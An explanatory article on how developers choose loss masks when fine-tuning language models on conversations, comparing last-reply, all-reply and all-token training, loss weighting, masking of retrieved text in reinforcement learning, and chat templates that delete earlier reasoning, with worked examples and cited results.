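# Training on whole conversations or only on the last reply: effects on what a language model learns

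## How a conversation becomes training material

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that continues text. Developers first train the model on a large amount of ordinary writing, then on conversations so that it replies to people instead of extending their sentences. They have to choose whether the model should learn to produce only its last reply in a conversation, all of its replies, or the whole conversation, including the user's messages. If they train with scores instead of examples, they also have to choose whether a good or bad result late in the conversation counts for the replies that led up to it. Both choices affect what the model learns to do early in a conversation, when the outcome is still open.

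A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every possible next token, based on all the tokens so far. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, repeating both steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. A conversation must therefore be converted into a single sequence of tokens before the model can read it. Developers do this with a chat template, a format that puts special markers around each message to show who wrote it and where it ends. The writers are usually the user, the assistant (the model itself) and the "system", whose message comes first and contains standing instructions.

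After pretraining alone, a model may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates. Supervised fine-tuning changes this by training the model to imitate good replies that the developer supplies. It raises the probability that the model gives to each token in those replies. The error on a token, called its loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.5 gives 0.7, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The model predicts each token from the example's actual preceding text, even where it would have written something different.

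### One conversation under three masks

In an invented conversation about a spreadsheet, a user complains that a formula returns an error. The model uses 20 tokens to ask for the program's name and the text of the error message. The user answers, and the model proposes a fix in 60 tokens. The user reports that the fix failed, and the model then finds the real cause and explains the repair in 120 tokens. If each of the three user messages has 30 tokens, the whole transcript has 290 tokens, not counting the markers.

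Developers specify what the model should learn from it with a loss mask, a list that holds a one for every token the model should learn to predict and a zero for every other token. Three masks are possible for the same transcript:

| Part of the transcript | Tokens | Last-reply training | All-reply training | All-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's complaint | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model's question | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
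| User's answer | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model's fix that fails | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| User's report of the failure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model's repair that works | 120 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens with a one | | 120 | 200 | 290 |

Under last-reply training, the model learns to produce the repair after a failed fix, but not the failed fix itself. Under all-reply training, it also learns to produce the opening question and the failed fix. Under all-token training, 31 per cent of the targets are the user's words. In every case the model still receives all the text before each target, because a zero in the loss mask removes a token from the loss but not from the context.

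The loss for the transcript is then

L = − ( Σ mₜ · log pₜ ) / ( Σ mₜ )

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t, and mₜ is the mask's zero or one for that token. In words: add up the losses on the unmasked tokens and divide by how many there are. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, used the all-reply version to train their Tülu models, and printed the formula without the division. Undivided, a conversation with more reply tokens simply contributes more to the total.

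*Tutorial 201* from Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, shows the masks on real tokens. Its example is a two-reply exchange about the longest-lived rodent, which is 100 tokens long including all markers. The last-reply mask leaves 32 tokens as targets, and the all-reply mask leaves 47. The 15 extra targets are the first answer, "The naked mole rat, which can live over 30 years", and its end marker, which is included because a model has to learn when to stop.

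That company's software trains on only the last reply by default. OpenAI's service trained on all assistant messages by default, according to documentation quoted in a developer-forum thread, *How to assign weights during chat based fine tuning?*, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes an optional weight of 0 or 1 that lets developers switch off training on chosen messages. A developer who uses the same file of conversations on both services with the default settings may therefore train on different text without noticing.

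The same masks apply to agents, which are models that call tools such as a search engine or a code runner and read the results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training agents, gives a one to text the model wrote (its reasoning, tool calls and final answer) and a zero to text from the environment (tool results and retrieved passages). A developer may also mask some of the model's own text. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code for graphics processors, keeps earlier attempts and their error messages as context but computes the loss only on the final attempt, so that the model does not imitate code that failed.

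### How much each reply counts

When several replies are targets, they need not count equally. The formula above averages over all target tokens, so a reply's share of the loss is its share of those tokens. In the spreadsheet conversation, the opening question has 20 of the 200 target tokens, so it counts for 10 per cent of the loss, while the failed fix counts for 30 per cent and the repair for 60 per cent. A developer can instead average the loss within each reply and then average the three results. Each reply then counts for a third of the loss, and a token in the opening question counts six times as much as a token in the repair.

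The choice between token averaging and reply averaging matters most when some replies are harder for the model to predict than others. Suppose its average loss per token is 2.0 on the question, 1.0 on the failed fix and 0.5 on the repair. Token averaging gives a total loss of 0.8, and the question accounts for a quarter of it. Reply averaging gives about 1.17, and the question accounts for 57 per cent. Reply averaging would therefore put much more weight on getting that one short message right. Neither scheme is correct in general, because a short message may be a clarifying question that decides how the conversation goes, or it may be a greeting.

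The same issue comes up in reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores. The unit there is usually a whole agent run. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of what makes agent training stable, notes that averaging over all tokens gives long runs more total weight, while averaging within each run first gives each token in a short run more weight than a token in a long one.

When software cuts one run into several training samples, averaging by sample gives more weight to runs that were cut into more pieces. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three runs. Run A has two samples, of 50 and 100 tokens; run B has three of 30 tokens each; run C has one of 40. Averaging by sample gives run B half of the total weight, although it holds only 32 per cent of the tokens. Averaging by run gives each run a third.

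Such cuts are common. In the coding-agent training that He and colleagues report, only 36 per cent of runs stayed in one piece. Changing from token averaging to averaging by run, with everything else held the same, raised the best score on held-out tasks from 33.1 to 38.2 per cent. The setting with the original scheme for computing rewards fell in between, at 35.0 per cent. The comparison covers one model and one kind of task, but a five-point difference from changing only the denominator is a good reason to check the weighting before crediting a result to the choice of mask.

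### One pass, or one example for each reply

A developer can train on all replies in two ways. The first is to feed the whole spreadsheet transcript to the model once, with ones on all three replies. The second is to cut the transcript into three examples: the complaint and the question, the conversation through the failed fix, and the full conversation. Each example has ones only on its last reply. The textbook calls this second method "unrolling" a conversation.

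The full transcript and the cut-down example give the same loss on every token they both train on, provided the history (everything before the reply in question) is written identically in both. The loss on a token depends on the probability the model gave it, and the model computes that probability from earlier tokens only, because a built-in block stops each position from drawing on later ones. When the model predicts the failed fix in the full transcript, the later repair is in the input but has no effect. The complaint, the question and the user's answer do have an effect, and they are the same in the cut-down example. Goru, Mehta and Jain (2025) express this as an equation in *Efficient Single-Pass Training for Multi-Turn Reasoning*, where the loss from one pass over all N replies equals the sum of the losses from N separate passes. The histories no longer match if, for instance, the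 software deletes the model's earlier reasoning, as it often does for models that reason before they answer.

Splitting a conversation does not in itself change what the model learns from a given token, but it can change the weighting and the batching. If a conversation is split into three examples, averaging the loss within each one amounts to reply averaging, while one pass over the whole conversation with the usual formula is token averaging. Training also updates the model after each batch, so if the three pieces land in different batches, the model will have changed slightly between the first and the third. He and colleagues recommend keeping all pieces of one agent run in the same update for this reason.

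The main practical difference is the amount of computation. The three spreadsheet examples contain 50, 140 and 290 tokens, or 480 in total, compared with 290 for the single pass, because each later example repeats the earlier messages. The gap widens as conversations get longer. For conversations with N replies of similar size, Goru and colleagues estimate that computation grows with the cube of N for separate passes and with the square of N for a single pass. According to LMSYS (2026), keeping each coding task of 30 to 50 turns in one sequence reduces computation by about a factor of ten (a turn is one message to the model and its reply).

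The equivalence also means that the label "last reply only" can be misleading. For example, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The version without visible reasoning is trained with a loss on every reply. The reasoning version has a loss on the final reply only, but its developers make up to five examples from each conversation, each ending at a different reply. Most earlier replies in a short conversation therefore become targets too. Last-reply training differs in substance from all-reply training only when some earlier replies are never used as the final reply.

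### What an early reply is trained for

In supervised training, the loss on an early reply does not depend on what follows it. In the spreadsheet conversation, the loss on the model's question depends only on the complaint before it and the tokens of the question, so it would be the same if the user had then left in annoyance. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) calls such training consequence-blind. The example text exists before training starts, so the model's predictions cannot change what comes next in it, and choosing words that would make later replies easier or better does not lower the loss.

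A model can still learn foresight by copying people who plan ahead, since it will write what they wrote, including their clarifying questions. While reading an early token, it can also compute results that help it predict later ones, and training rewards this because it lowers the loss on those later tokens. janus cites evidence that models retrieve facts about a noun as soon as it appears, well before any question about it. The loss on later tokens also shapes how the model processes masked text. In last-reply training, for example, the loss on the repair affects how the model reads the failed fix, but does not make the model more likely to write a failed fix.

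Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed examples with replies the model writes itself. A person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. In simple versions, the update resembles the masked loss, with each token's log-probability multiplied by how far the reply's score is above or below the average for comparable attempts. Much of this training uses one prompt, one reply and one score, as the textbook explains, so there is no later reply for the first one to affect.

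In *Beyond Single-Turn*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) write the objective for a multi-turn conversation as the expected sum of the scores over all turns, u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T. They distinguish fixed histories, where the model's reply has no influence on the next message, from interactive settings, where a clarifying question may bring out a constraint the user had not mentioned. An early reply can add to the sum through its effect on a later reply only in an interactive setting.

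Suppose a conversation has two turns. If the model answers immediately, it scores 0.6 on the first turn and 0.5 on the second, because it guessed what the user wanted. If it asks a question first, it scores 0.3 on the first turn and 0.9 on the second.

| Score that counts for the first reply | Answering at once | Asking a question | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn only | 0.6 | 0.3 | Fewer questions |
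| Sum of both turns | 1.1 | 1.2 | More questions |
| None: training updates only the last reply | – | – | No change |

With own-turn scores, the model learns to answer at once, and its conversations end up worse overall. Adding later scores to each reply's own score makes asking a question first the better choice, though by a small margin. If the model starts out asking half the time, a question scores 0.15 below average under own-turn scoring and only 0.05 above average under the sum. The margin also depends on counting later scores as much as earlier ones. Some reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, and once the second score counts for less than three quarters of its value, answering at once scores higher again.

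If training updates the model only on its last reply, the model gets better at the second turn, whether its first turn was a question or a guess. But training doesn't use the score to adjust the choice between asking and guessing, so the model will keep asking about as often as before, apart from side effects that arise because the same network produces every reply.

### Copying only the conversations that ended well

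In a common method that falls between plain imitation and reinforcement learning, the developer collects many transcripts, discards those that ended badly, and trains the model to copy the rest. This method uses the supervised loss but still favors replies that help the conversation end well.

The second-turn scores in the example can be read as chances of a good ending, 0.9 after a question and 0.5 after an immediate answer. Of 100 conversations, 50 of each kind, the filter keeps 45 that began with a question and 25 that began with an answer. A model that faithfully copies the mix of first replies in the kept conversations will ask a question 64 per cent of the time. If it then generates new conversations and the developer filters them the same way, the figure rises to 76 per cent. The loss on each first reply still depends only on the text before it, but the later outcome affects which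 transcripts the developer keeps. Consequence-blindness assumes that the training text is independent of what the model does, and this filtering breaks that assumption.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) accordingly describes the method as supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward, with a weight of zero for failures, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same idea of reward weighting to connect the two kinds of training. A short derivation shows the link. Let q be the probability of a transcript under the model that generated it, p its probability under the model in training, and R its outcome, one for success and zero for failure. The new model's expected reward is the sum of p · R over all transcripts, which equals the sum of q · (p/q) · R. Since x is never less than 1 + log x, that sum is at least

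Σ q · R · (1 + log p − log q).

Only the term with log p changes during training, and that term is the supervised log-probability of the successful transcripts. Increasing it raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound equals the expected reward when the new model gives every successful transcript the same probability as the old model did, and the gap grows as the two models' probabilities for those transcripts diverge.

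The derivation also determines which mask to use. Given the same history, the user's messages have the same probability under both models, so they cancel in p/q. Only the probabilities of the model's replies remain, and including all of them gives the all-reply mask. With a last-reply mask on the same 70 conversations, the model would learn to copy good endings but would still ask 50 per cent of the time.

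Filtering discards whatever the model could have learned from failed conversations. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training web agents, reports that such methods tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning. Filtering is also a coarse method of credit assignment, which means deciding how much credit each reply deserves for the result. The spreadsheet conversation ended well, so the filter would keep it, and training on all replies would then teach the model to imitate both the failed fix and the one that worked.

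## Training on the words of users and tools

All-token training gives a model practice at writing text that users and tools will supply when it is in use. From the spreadsheet conversation, for example, it learns what an annoyed user tends to type.

In principle, training on users' words need not do harm. The model can learn to write one way after the marker that opens a user's message and another way after the marker that opens its own, and the software only has it generate text after its own. But the same network produces both kinds of text, so keeping them separate depends on how well the model has learned what the markers mean. Part of each update also goes to predicting the user's words when it could have gone to the replies.

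### What practitioners report

Alignment researchers often fine-tune a model on conversations to give it a particular behavior they want to study. One researcher who supervises such projects considers training on all tokens the most common mistake in them, and advises masking everything except the assistant's replies. A friend of this researcher made the mistake in 2021 with a customer-service model. The model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment during a demonstration for a potential customer, and the friend eventually traced it to something a user had once said to the model. Masking would have kept that message out of the training targets. The story is secondhand and does not mention retraining the model with the mask.

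Another practitioner asked why the extra targets would hurt, since models often improve when they also train on a related task, which is the idea behind pretraining. The researcher replied that the warning was mainly about experiments, and that it would be mildly surprising if ordinary commercial models often behaved strangely for this reason.

Other people had also seen problems. One trains "password-locked" models, which show some ability only when the prompt contains a password, and finds that training only on the replies makes it easier to teach this without disrupting the model's other abilities. This person thinks the mask matters most when the transcripts contain long system prompts, and suggests two reasons. First, such projects usually use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged, and irrelevant text may use up that limited capacity.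 Second, many transcripts share the same system prompt, so the model may memorize it word for word and get worse in general, as it might after many passes over any repeated text. Someone else discovered a missing mask by using an interpretability tool, which examines a model's internal computations. The results suggested that the model was making oddly strong predictions about how the human would behave before the human had written anything.

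These are all recollections without measured comparisons, but a calculation can illustrate the point about long system prompts. Suppose the 290-token spreadsheet conversation starts with a system prompt of 2,000 tokens. The all-token average then covers 2,290 tokens, and the weight of each reply token falls by a factor of more than eleven, from 1/200 to 1/2,290. If every transcript starts with the same prompt, the model soon predicts it almost perfectly. The prompt then adds almost nothing to the loss, but its tokens still count in the denominator. The replies therefore have a weaker effect on each update, unless the developer raises the learning rate or the training software rescales updates automatically, as much of it does. Slower learning from the replies could explain some of the trouble that people attribute to learning the wrong text.

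Training only on replies still teaches a model to predict some of the user's words, because replies often quote them. But copying a passage already in the context is much easier than composing a new user message, and it is unclear how much a model learns about composing user messages from copying parts of them.

### A comparison on film dialogue

Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) directly compare last-reply and all-token training in *Stranger, Fan, or Peer*. They study models that play characters in two-person dialogues, where each character has a short biography. These models are known to copy phrases from the biography when they should be speaking in character.

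The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model that already follows instructions, on film dialogues. They trained one version to predict only the target character's last turn and another to predict every token, including the instructions, both biographies and all earlier turns by both characters. Each version then generated 4,375 dialogues of eight turns. A separate judge model received each dialogue with three biographies and had to pick the target character's. The researchers also varied whether the judge could see the partner's biography and turns. To measure copying, they counted the dialogues in which a character's turns shared at least one rare word with a biography.

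| Measure (per cent) | No fine-tuning | All-token training | Last-reply training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge correct, shown partner's biography and turns | 95.3 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| Judge correct, shown partner's biography only | 95.7 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
| Judge correct, shown partner's turns only | 94.7 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Judge correct, shown neither | 96.2 | 71.2 | 67.2 |
| Target's biography copied in target's turns | 42.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
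| Partner's biography copied in target's turns | 31.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Target's biography copied in partner's turns | 29.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Occhipinti and colleagues chose last-reply training for their main experiments because it reduced several forms of copying while the judge did equally well from the turns alone. The evidence for less copying is weak. Converted into numbers of dialogues, the three measures of copying fell from 129 to 116, rose from 59 to 74, and fell from 115 to 83 with last-reply training. Only the last difference is larger than chance variation between dialogues would easily produce. The drop in the judge's accuracy when it saw nothing of the partner is clearer, at four percentage points or about 175 dialogues. But higher accuracy is not always better, because a character who recites its biography is easy to identify. Each version comes from a single training run, so a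 rerun might shift any of these numbers.

Moving from last-reply to all-token training adds the target character's earlier turns, along with the partner's turns, the biographies and the instructions. The comparison therefore can't show whether the extra accuracy came from training on more of the target's turns or from training on the other text. A third version, trained on all of the target's turns and nothing else, would have separated the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

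The experiment does show that, in this setting, the choice of mask mattered far less than whether the model was fine-tuned at all. Under either mask, fine-tuning cut the share of dialogues in which the target copied its own biography from 42 per cent to about 3 per cent, even though all-token training also taught the model to predict the biographies. This is some evidence against the simplest fear, that a model will recite whatever text it learned to predict. The experiment did not test for the loss of general abilities that the practitioners describe.

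### When a loss on the prompt helped

Two papers from 2024 found that training on the prompt could improve a model. Both started from models that had only been pretrained, and looked mainly at exchanges with one prompt and one answer.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, weighted prompt and answer tokens equally in the training loss and left out only the fixed template markers. They compared this with a loss on the answer alone, using Llama 2 7B and seven training sets. Including the prompt raised the average score on 18 standard language tasks for all seven sets, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. On AlpacaEval 1.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate roughly doubled for two sets but stayed low, rising from 4.4 to 9.8 per cent and from 5.1 to 10.1 per cent. With LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully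 chosen examples with long answers, the win rate hardly changed (33.1 against 32.9 per cent).

The gains were largest when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. A model trained only on a few thousand very short answers can soon memorize them, and training on the prompts gives it something else to learn. The losses on LIMA fit this explanation. The model trained on both prompts and answers had a higher loss on the answers in its training data than the model trained only on answers (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on answers in new data (1.17 against 1.32).

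Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let users set the prompt's weight in the training loss, with a default of 0.01. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried ten weights between 0 and 1 on two models and three training sets, 60 runs in all, and tested each run on 13 benchmarks. The weight had a statistically significant effect only for the training set with short answers, where the average answer was a twelfth as long as the prompt. The estimated best weight was 0.24. Small weights raised scores on multiple-choice and short-answer tests by less than two percentage points. On tests that call for long answers, the gain was around twenty points, and the best weight was close to 1.

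That second result is hard to apply to users' words because of how Huerta-Enochian and Ko built the short-answer set. They took ordinary examples with long answers and reversed them, so the model received an AI-written answer and had to guess the question. The prompt in a reversed example therefore consists mostly of an assistant's answer. A loss on such prompts trains the model to write long answers, which the long-answer tests reward. Huerta-Enochian and Ko themselves suggest that the model learned patterns of generation from the prompt.

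The advice that developers can safely ignore the weight when answers are long also needs some caution. The statistical model did not fit properly for either of the long-answer sets, so failing to find an effect there does not show that the weight has none. In a follow-up on two sets with more balanced lengths, performance tended to rise slightly as the weight increased.

In a larger study, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) separately varied how much the prompt and the answer counted in the loss. They tested 35 combinations of weights for each of 15 pairings of a model and a training set. Averaged over five benchmarks, full weight on both was best in one pairing, and the usual loss on answers alone was best in none. The best combination beat the usual loss by 6.55 per cent on average.

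Those figures make the usual loss look worse than it is. If all 35 combinations were equally good, any one of them would still have about a 65 per cent chance of never coming first in 15 contests. Picking the best of 35 on the same benchmarks that measure the gain also guarantees a gain of at least zero. Six pairings with gains above 10 per cent raise the average a lot; the median gain was between 2 and 3 per cent. Some of the large gains, such as a rise from 54.1 to 62.7 for Llama 3 8B, are hard to attribute to luck, but the study gives no single pair of weights that a developer could adopt.

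Chatterjee and colleagues also found that higher prompt weights went with longer answers relative to prompts, the reverse of what Shi and colleagues found in 2024. This rank correlation was 0.5 across three training sets. With three items and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so 0.5 is almost no evidence of a relationship. The 2024 finding has better support because Shi and colleagues compared more training sets and also varied the number of examples while holding the length ratio at about ten.

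The 2024 results matter most for chat training with few examples or very short replies, where a moderate weight on the prompt is worth testing against the reply mask. They are weaker evidence about long conversations, where the replies provide plenty of targets. The benchmarks would also miss the problem in the customer-service story, because a model can gain two points on multiple-choice questions and still occasionally imitate a rude customer.

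### Retrieved text in reinforcement learning

In supervised training, a model learns to predict the text that tools return if that text is included in the loss, much as it learns to predict the user's words when they are included. In *KnowCoder-A1*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune an agent to answer questions from a database. They mask the tools' output from the loss so that it does not interfere with the model's reasoning, but they do not test the effect of the mask.

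In reinforcement learning, leaving out the mask causes a different error. Search results drop out of the calculation for the same reason that the user's messages did in the derivation for filtered conversations: given the same history, their probability does not depend on the model's weights. What remains is

change in expected reward = average of A · Σ Iₜ · (gradient of log pₜ)

where A is how far the run's score is above or below average, and Iₜ is one for tokens the model wrote and zero for retrieved tokens. The gradient of log pₜ is the direction in which to change the weights to make token t more likely. The mask therefore follows from the mathematics of the objective, whereas in supervised training it is a choice about what the model should learn.

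Suppose a model has to say who won the 1998 football World Cup. It searches and retrieves a passage that correctly names France, then misreads it and answers Brazil. The run scores below average, so A is negative. Without a mask, the update lowers the probability of the correct passage, as if the model had written it. A supervised loss on the same passage would have raised that probability. If the model had answered correctly, both methods would have made the passage more likely.

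Over many runs these pushes partly cancel and act as noise. A tendency to favor passages that appear in successful runs remains, and it trains the model to write useful search results itself when its job is to search for them. A supervised loss reaches its minimum when the model's predictions match how often each passage occurs, but a loss that pushes a passage's probability down has no such minimum, although most methods limit the size of each update.

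In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) mask retrieved tokens for this kind of training. Their formula also divides by the number of tokens the model wrote, so a long search result does not reduce the weight of the model's own tokens. They apply the same mask to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. They report that the mask made training more stable and improved results on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model on which they compared training with and without it. The paper's headline improvements of 41 and 20 per cent compare the whole method with other ways of using retrieved text, so they do not measure the mask's contribution.

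Several similar projects adopted the mask. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents because the model is not meant to generate them, and *MaskSearch* (2025) uses the mask in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but not the evidence that the model extracts from them in its own words. The evidence may contain the same facts as the documents, but the model chose what to extract, so it makes sense for the score to affect how it chooses next time.

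### Predicting the other side on purpose

Developers sometimes want a model to learn to predict the words of users or tools. A model that can predict what a command will print could notice a likely error before running it, or replace a tool that is slow or expensive to use during training. For this purpose, the tool results should be targets with a supervised loss, because the model should learn to match what the tool returns whether or not the run succeeded.

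A model that writes convincing tool results could also invent them in real use. Agent software can prevent this by stopping generation as soon as the model finishes a tool call, then inserting the real results before the model continues. Search-R1 does this for search queries.

Models that play the user are useful for a similar reason, since they can answer questions that the assistant did not ask in the recorded conversation. To train one, a developer can reverse the reply mask, so that the user's messages are targets and the assistant's replies are context. The model also needs a description of the user's goal, because no conversation precedes the first message. Simulating a user is harder than guessing a question from its answer, as in Huerta-Enochian and Ko's reversed examples, because a real user writes before seeing the reply.

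In some runs, Chatterjee and colleagues trained models only on the prompts, giving the answers zero weight. With a large and varied training set, these models still improved on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, compared with the same models before fine-tuning. With the two smaller sets, they improved mainly on a test of following explicit instructions. These results support the practitioner who asked why a related side task should hurt, at least for models fresh from pretraining. They don't show what happens to a model that already works as an assistant, which is the usual starting point in the projects where people report trouble.

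## Supervised training on the last reply or on every reply

In ordinary fine-tuning on chats, last-reply training uses the earlier replies only as context. How much the model fails to learn as a result depends on the data. *One-Pass to Reason* (Goru, Mehta and Jain, 2025) reports that 69 per cent of the 144,978 mathematics tutoring conversations in MathChatsync have exactly six turns. Last-reply training on this set would therefore take more than two thirds of its targets from sixth replies, and would train the model to answer an opening question only on conversations with a single turn. All-reply training would get six targets from each six-turn conversation, one at every depth. A model that could already chat would still be able to open a conversation after last-reply training, but the training would provide much less evidence that the new tutoring style applies to first replies too.

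Some skills appear almost entirely in the earlier replies. In the game of 20 Questions, one player picks a secret word and the other has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find it. The last question of a won game is the correct guess, so last-reply training would teach a model to name the word once the answers have nearly determined it, but not how to choose the earlier questions. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, fine-tuned two small models for this game on 8,918 turns that another model had produced. The success rate on new words rose from 0 to 10 per cent for the smaller model and from 5 to 13 per cent for the larger. Training only on the last reply would have discarded 19 of the 20 questions in a full-length game.

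Training only on the last reply makes sense when the earlier replies are poor examples. They may be failed attempts, like the first fix in the spreadsheet conversation, or they may come from a weaker model. But in ordinary chat logs, the last reply may only answer a "thanks", or it may be the bad answer that made the user leave.

### Ghost Attention in Llama 2

Meta's developers ran into unsuitable earlier replies in 2023, while training the chat version of Llama 2, a family of open models. The model tended to stop following a standing instruction, such as "act as Napoleon", after a few turns. To fix this, the developers used a method they named Ghost Attention. They took existing dialogues, attached an instruction to every user message, and had their latest chat model write replies, which followed the instruction because it was in each message. They then removed the instruction from every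 user message except the first, so that the model in training had to keep following an instruction given only at the start.

This meant that the earlier replies in the dialogue did not follow the instruction. If the instruction is to answer in French, and three replies in English come before the new one in French, all-reply training would give the model three examples of ignoring the instruction for every example of obeying it. The developers avoided this by setting the loss to zero on everything before the last turn. They reported that the trained model kept following its instructions for 20 or more turns.

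Setting the loss to zero compensated for a flaw in the data. If the developers had generated every reply under the instruction and kept those replies as the history, all of them would have been good targets. But the mixed history also gave the model practice at returning to French after several replies in English, which training on every reply in clean dialogues does not provide.

### When the template deletes earlier reasoning

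Models that reason before they answer create a different mismatch, even when every reply is good. When the next message arrives, many chat templates drop the old reasoning and keep only the visible reply, which saves room in the context. Goru and colleagues describe this as standard practice in the industry. As a result, a reply that the model wrote after its reasoning later appears in the history directly after the user's message.

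A small example shows what goes wrong. Each word, number and full stop counts as one token, and the template's markers don't count. The user writes "Add 7 and 5" (four tokens). The model reasons "sum is 12" (three tokens) and replies "Twelve." (two tokens). The user then writes "Now double it" (three tokens), and the model reasons "12 times 2" (three tokens) and replies "Twenty-four." (two tokens).

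In use, the model produces the first reply as part of a nine-token sequence. It reads "Add 7 and 5" and has to produce "sum", "is", "12", "Twelve" and the full stop. For the second reply, it reads "Add 7 and 5 Twelve. Now double it" and has to produce "12", "times", "2", "Twenty-four" and the full stop. Training should improve these ten predictions.

If a developer passes the whole conversation through the template, the template deletes "sum is 12", leaving a sequence of 14 tokens. The usual all-reply mask then selects only seven targets, one of which is "Twelve", directly after "5". The model should begin to reason at that point, but the training makes it more likely to answer immediately. Longer conversations make the problem worse. In a conversation of ten turns, nine of the ten replies would be examples of answering without reasoning.

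How much damage this does depends on the template. Some templates open every new reply with a marker that prompts the model to start reasoning. The early replies in the training text lack this marker, so the model can distinguish them from new replies and may still reason in use. Training on the early replies is then mostly wasted, because in use the model never has to write a reply without the marker.

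Keeping all the reasoning in the training sequence restores the ten targets, but the second reply is then trained on a different history from the one the model will see in use. While learning to write "12 times 2", the model can attend to "sum is 12", which the template deletes before the second reply in real use. That is harmless here because the reply "Twelve" contains the result. If the first reasoning had included something that the reply left out, such as an intermediate figure, the model could learn to rely on it even though it would be absent in use.

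Deleting tokens also shifts the positions of all later tokens, and a language model receives each token's position along with the token itself. The table shows the positions when the model is in use and in three ways of training on the whole conversation at once. The last of these is a remedy explained below.

| Piece | In use | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning kept | Replies duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
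| First message | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| First reasoning | 5–7 | absent | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| First reply, while the model writes it | 8–9 | 5–6 | 8–9 | 8–9 |
| First reply, as history | 5–6 | 5–6 | 8–9 | 5–6 |
| Second message | 7–9 | 7–9 | 10–12 | 7–9 |
| Second reasoning | 10–12 | 10–12 | 13–15 | 10–12 |
| Second reply | 13–14 | 13–14 | 16–17 | 13–14 |

A shift of three positions is unlikely to matter much, but the shift becomes large when each reply has thousands of reasoning tokens. Goru and colleagues warned in the first version of their paper that this could hurt performance, though they did not measure the effect.

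### Four remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to train only on the last reply. The template's output is correct for that reply, because deleting the earlier reasoning gives exactly the history the model will receive in use. In the miniature example, the model processes 14 tokens and learns from five, all of them correct, but it learns nothing from the first reply or its reasoning.

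Making a separate example for each reply recovers them. The first example has nine tokens and the second has 14, so the model processes 23 tokens and trains on all ten targets, each with its proper history. The Mellum2 developers used this method, which repeats the earlier messages in every example.

A developer can instead stop deleting the reasoning when the model is in use. One pass over all 17 tokens is then correct, because the history in training matches the history in use. However, the model has more text to process in use. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per reply, the history contains 20,000 extra tokens after ten turns, including any mistakes in the old reasoning. For agents this may be worthwhile, since the reasoning at one step often contains the plan for the next. Anyone who trains this way has to make sure that the software running the model keeps the reasoning too.

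*One-Pass to Reason* describes the fourth remedy, which puts each reply into the sequence twice. One copy is a training target and can draw on the reasoning before it. The other is only history, so it carries no loss and cannot draw on the reasoning. Later messages can draw on the history copy but not on the reasoning or the target copy. A custom attention mask, separate from the loss mask, enforces these rules by setting which earlier tokens each token can draw on. Position numbers repeat so that both copies have the positions they would have in use, as the last column of the table shows. Each target token therefore has the same visible history at the same positions as in a separate example, so the model gives it the same probability and the total loss is the same.

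In the miniature example, this takes 21 tokens instead of 23. The saving grows with the number of turns. Suppose every message, piece of reasoning and reply has the same length. For N turns, separate examples then contain N² + 2N pieces and the duplicated sequence contains 4N. The two are equally long at two turns, and at six turns the duplicated sequence is half as long. The saving is proportionally smaller when the reasoning is long, because separate examples don't repeat the reasoning either. If the reasoning is ten times as long as a message or a reply, six turns take the length of 102 messages as separate examples and 78 with duplication, a ratio of 1.3.

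The measured speedups are also modest. Goru and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 8,797 mathematics conversations. Compared with the fastest way of running separate examples, their method was 1.05 times as fast for the model with 4 billion parameters, 1.21 times for 8 billion and 1.22 times for 32 billion. It used about a third more memory. The method loses some speed because the fastest attention program does not accept custom masks, so it has to run on a slower one. When both methods ran on the slower program, the speedup was between 1.44 and 1.54 times.

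Those figures depend on packing, or filling each training sequence with several conversations to avoid wasting space. Without packing, the method was slower than separate examples for the two larger models. With packing, the 8-billion model trained 7 per cent slower than the baseline on conversations of one to five turns but 23 per cent faster on those of eight to sixteen. Processing a conversation in two halves kept much of the speed and, for the 8-billion model, cut the extra memory from 34 to 21 per cent.

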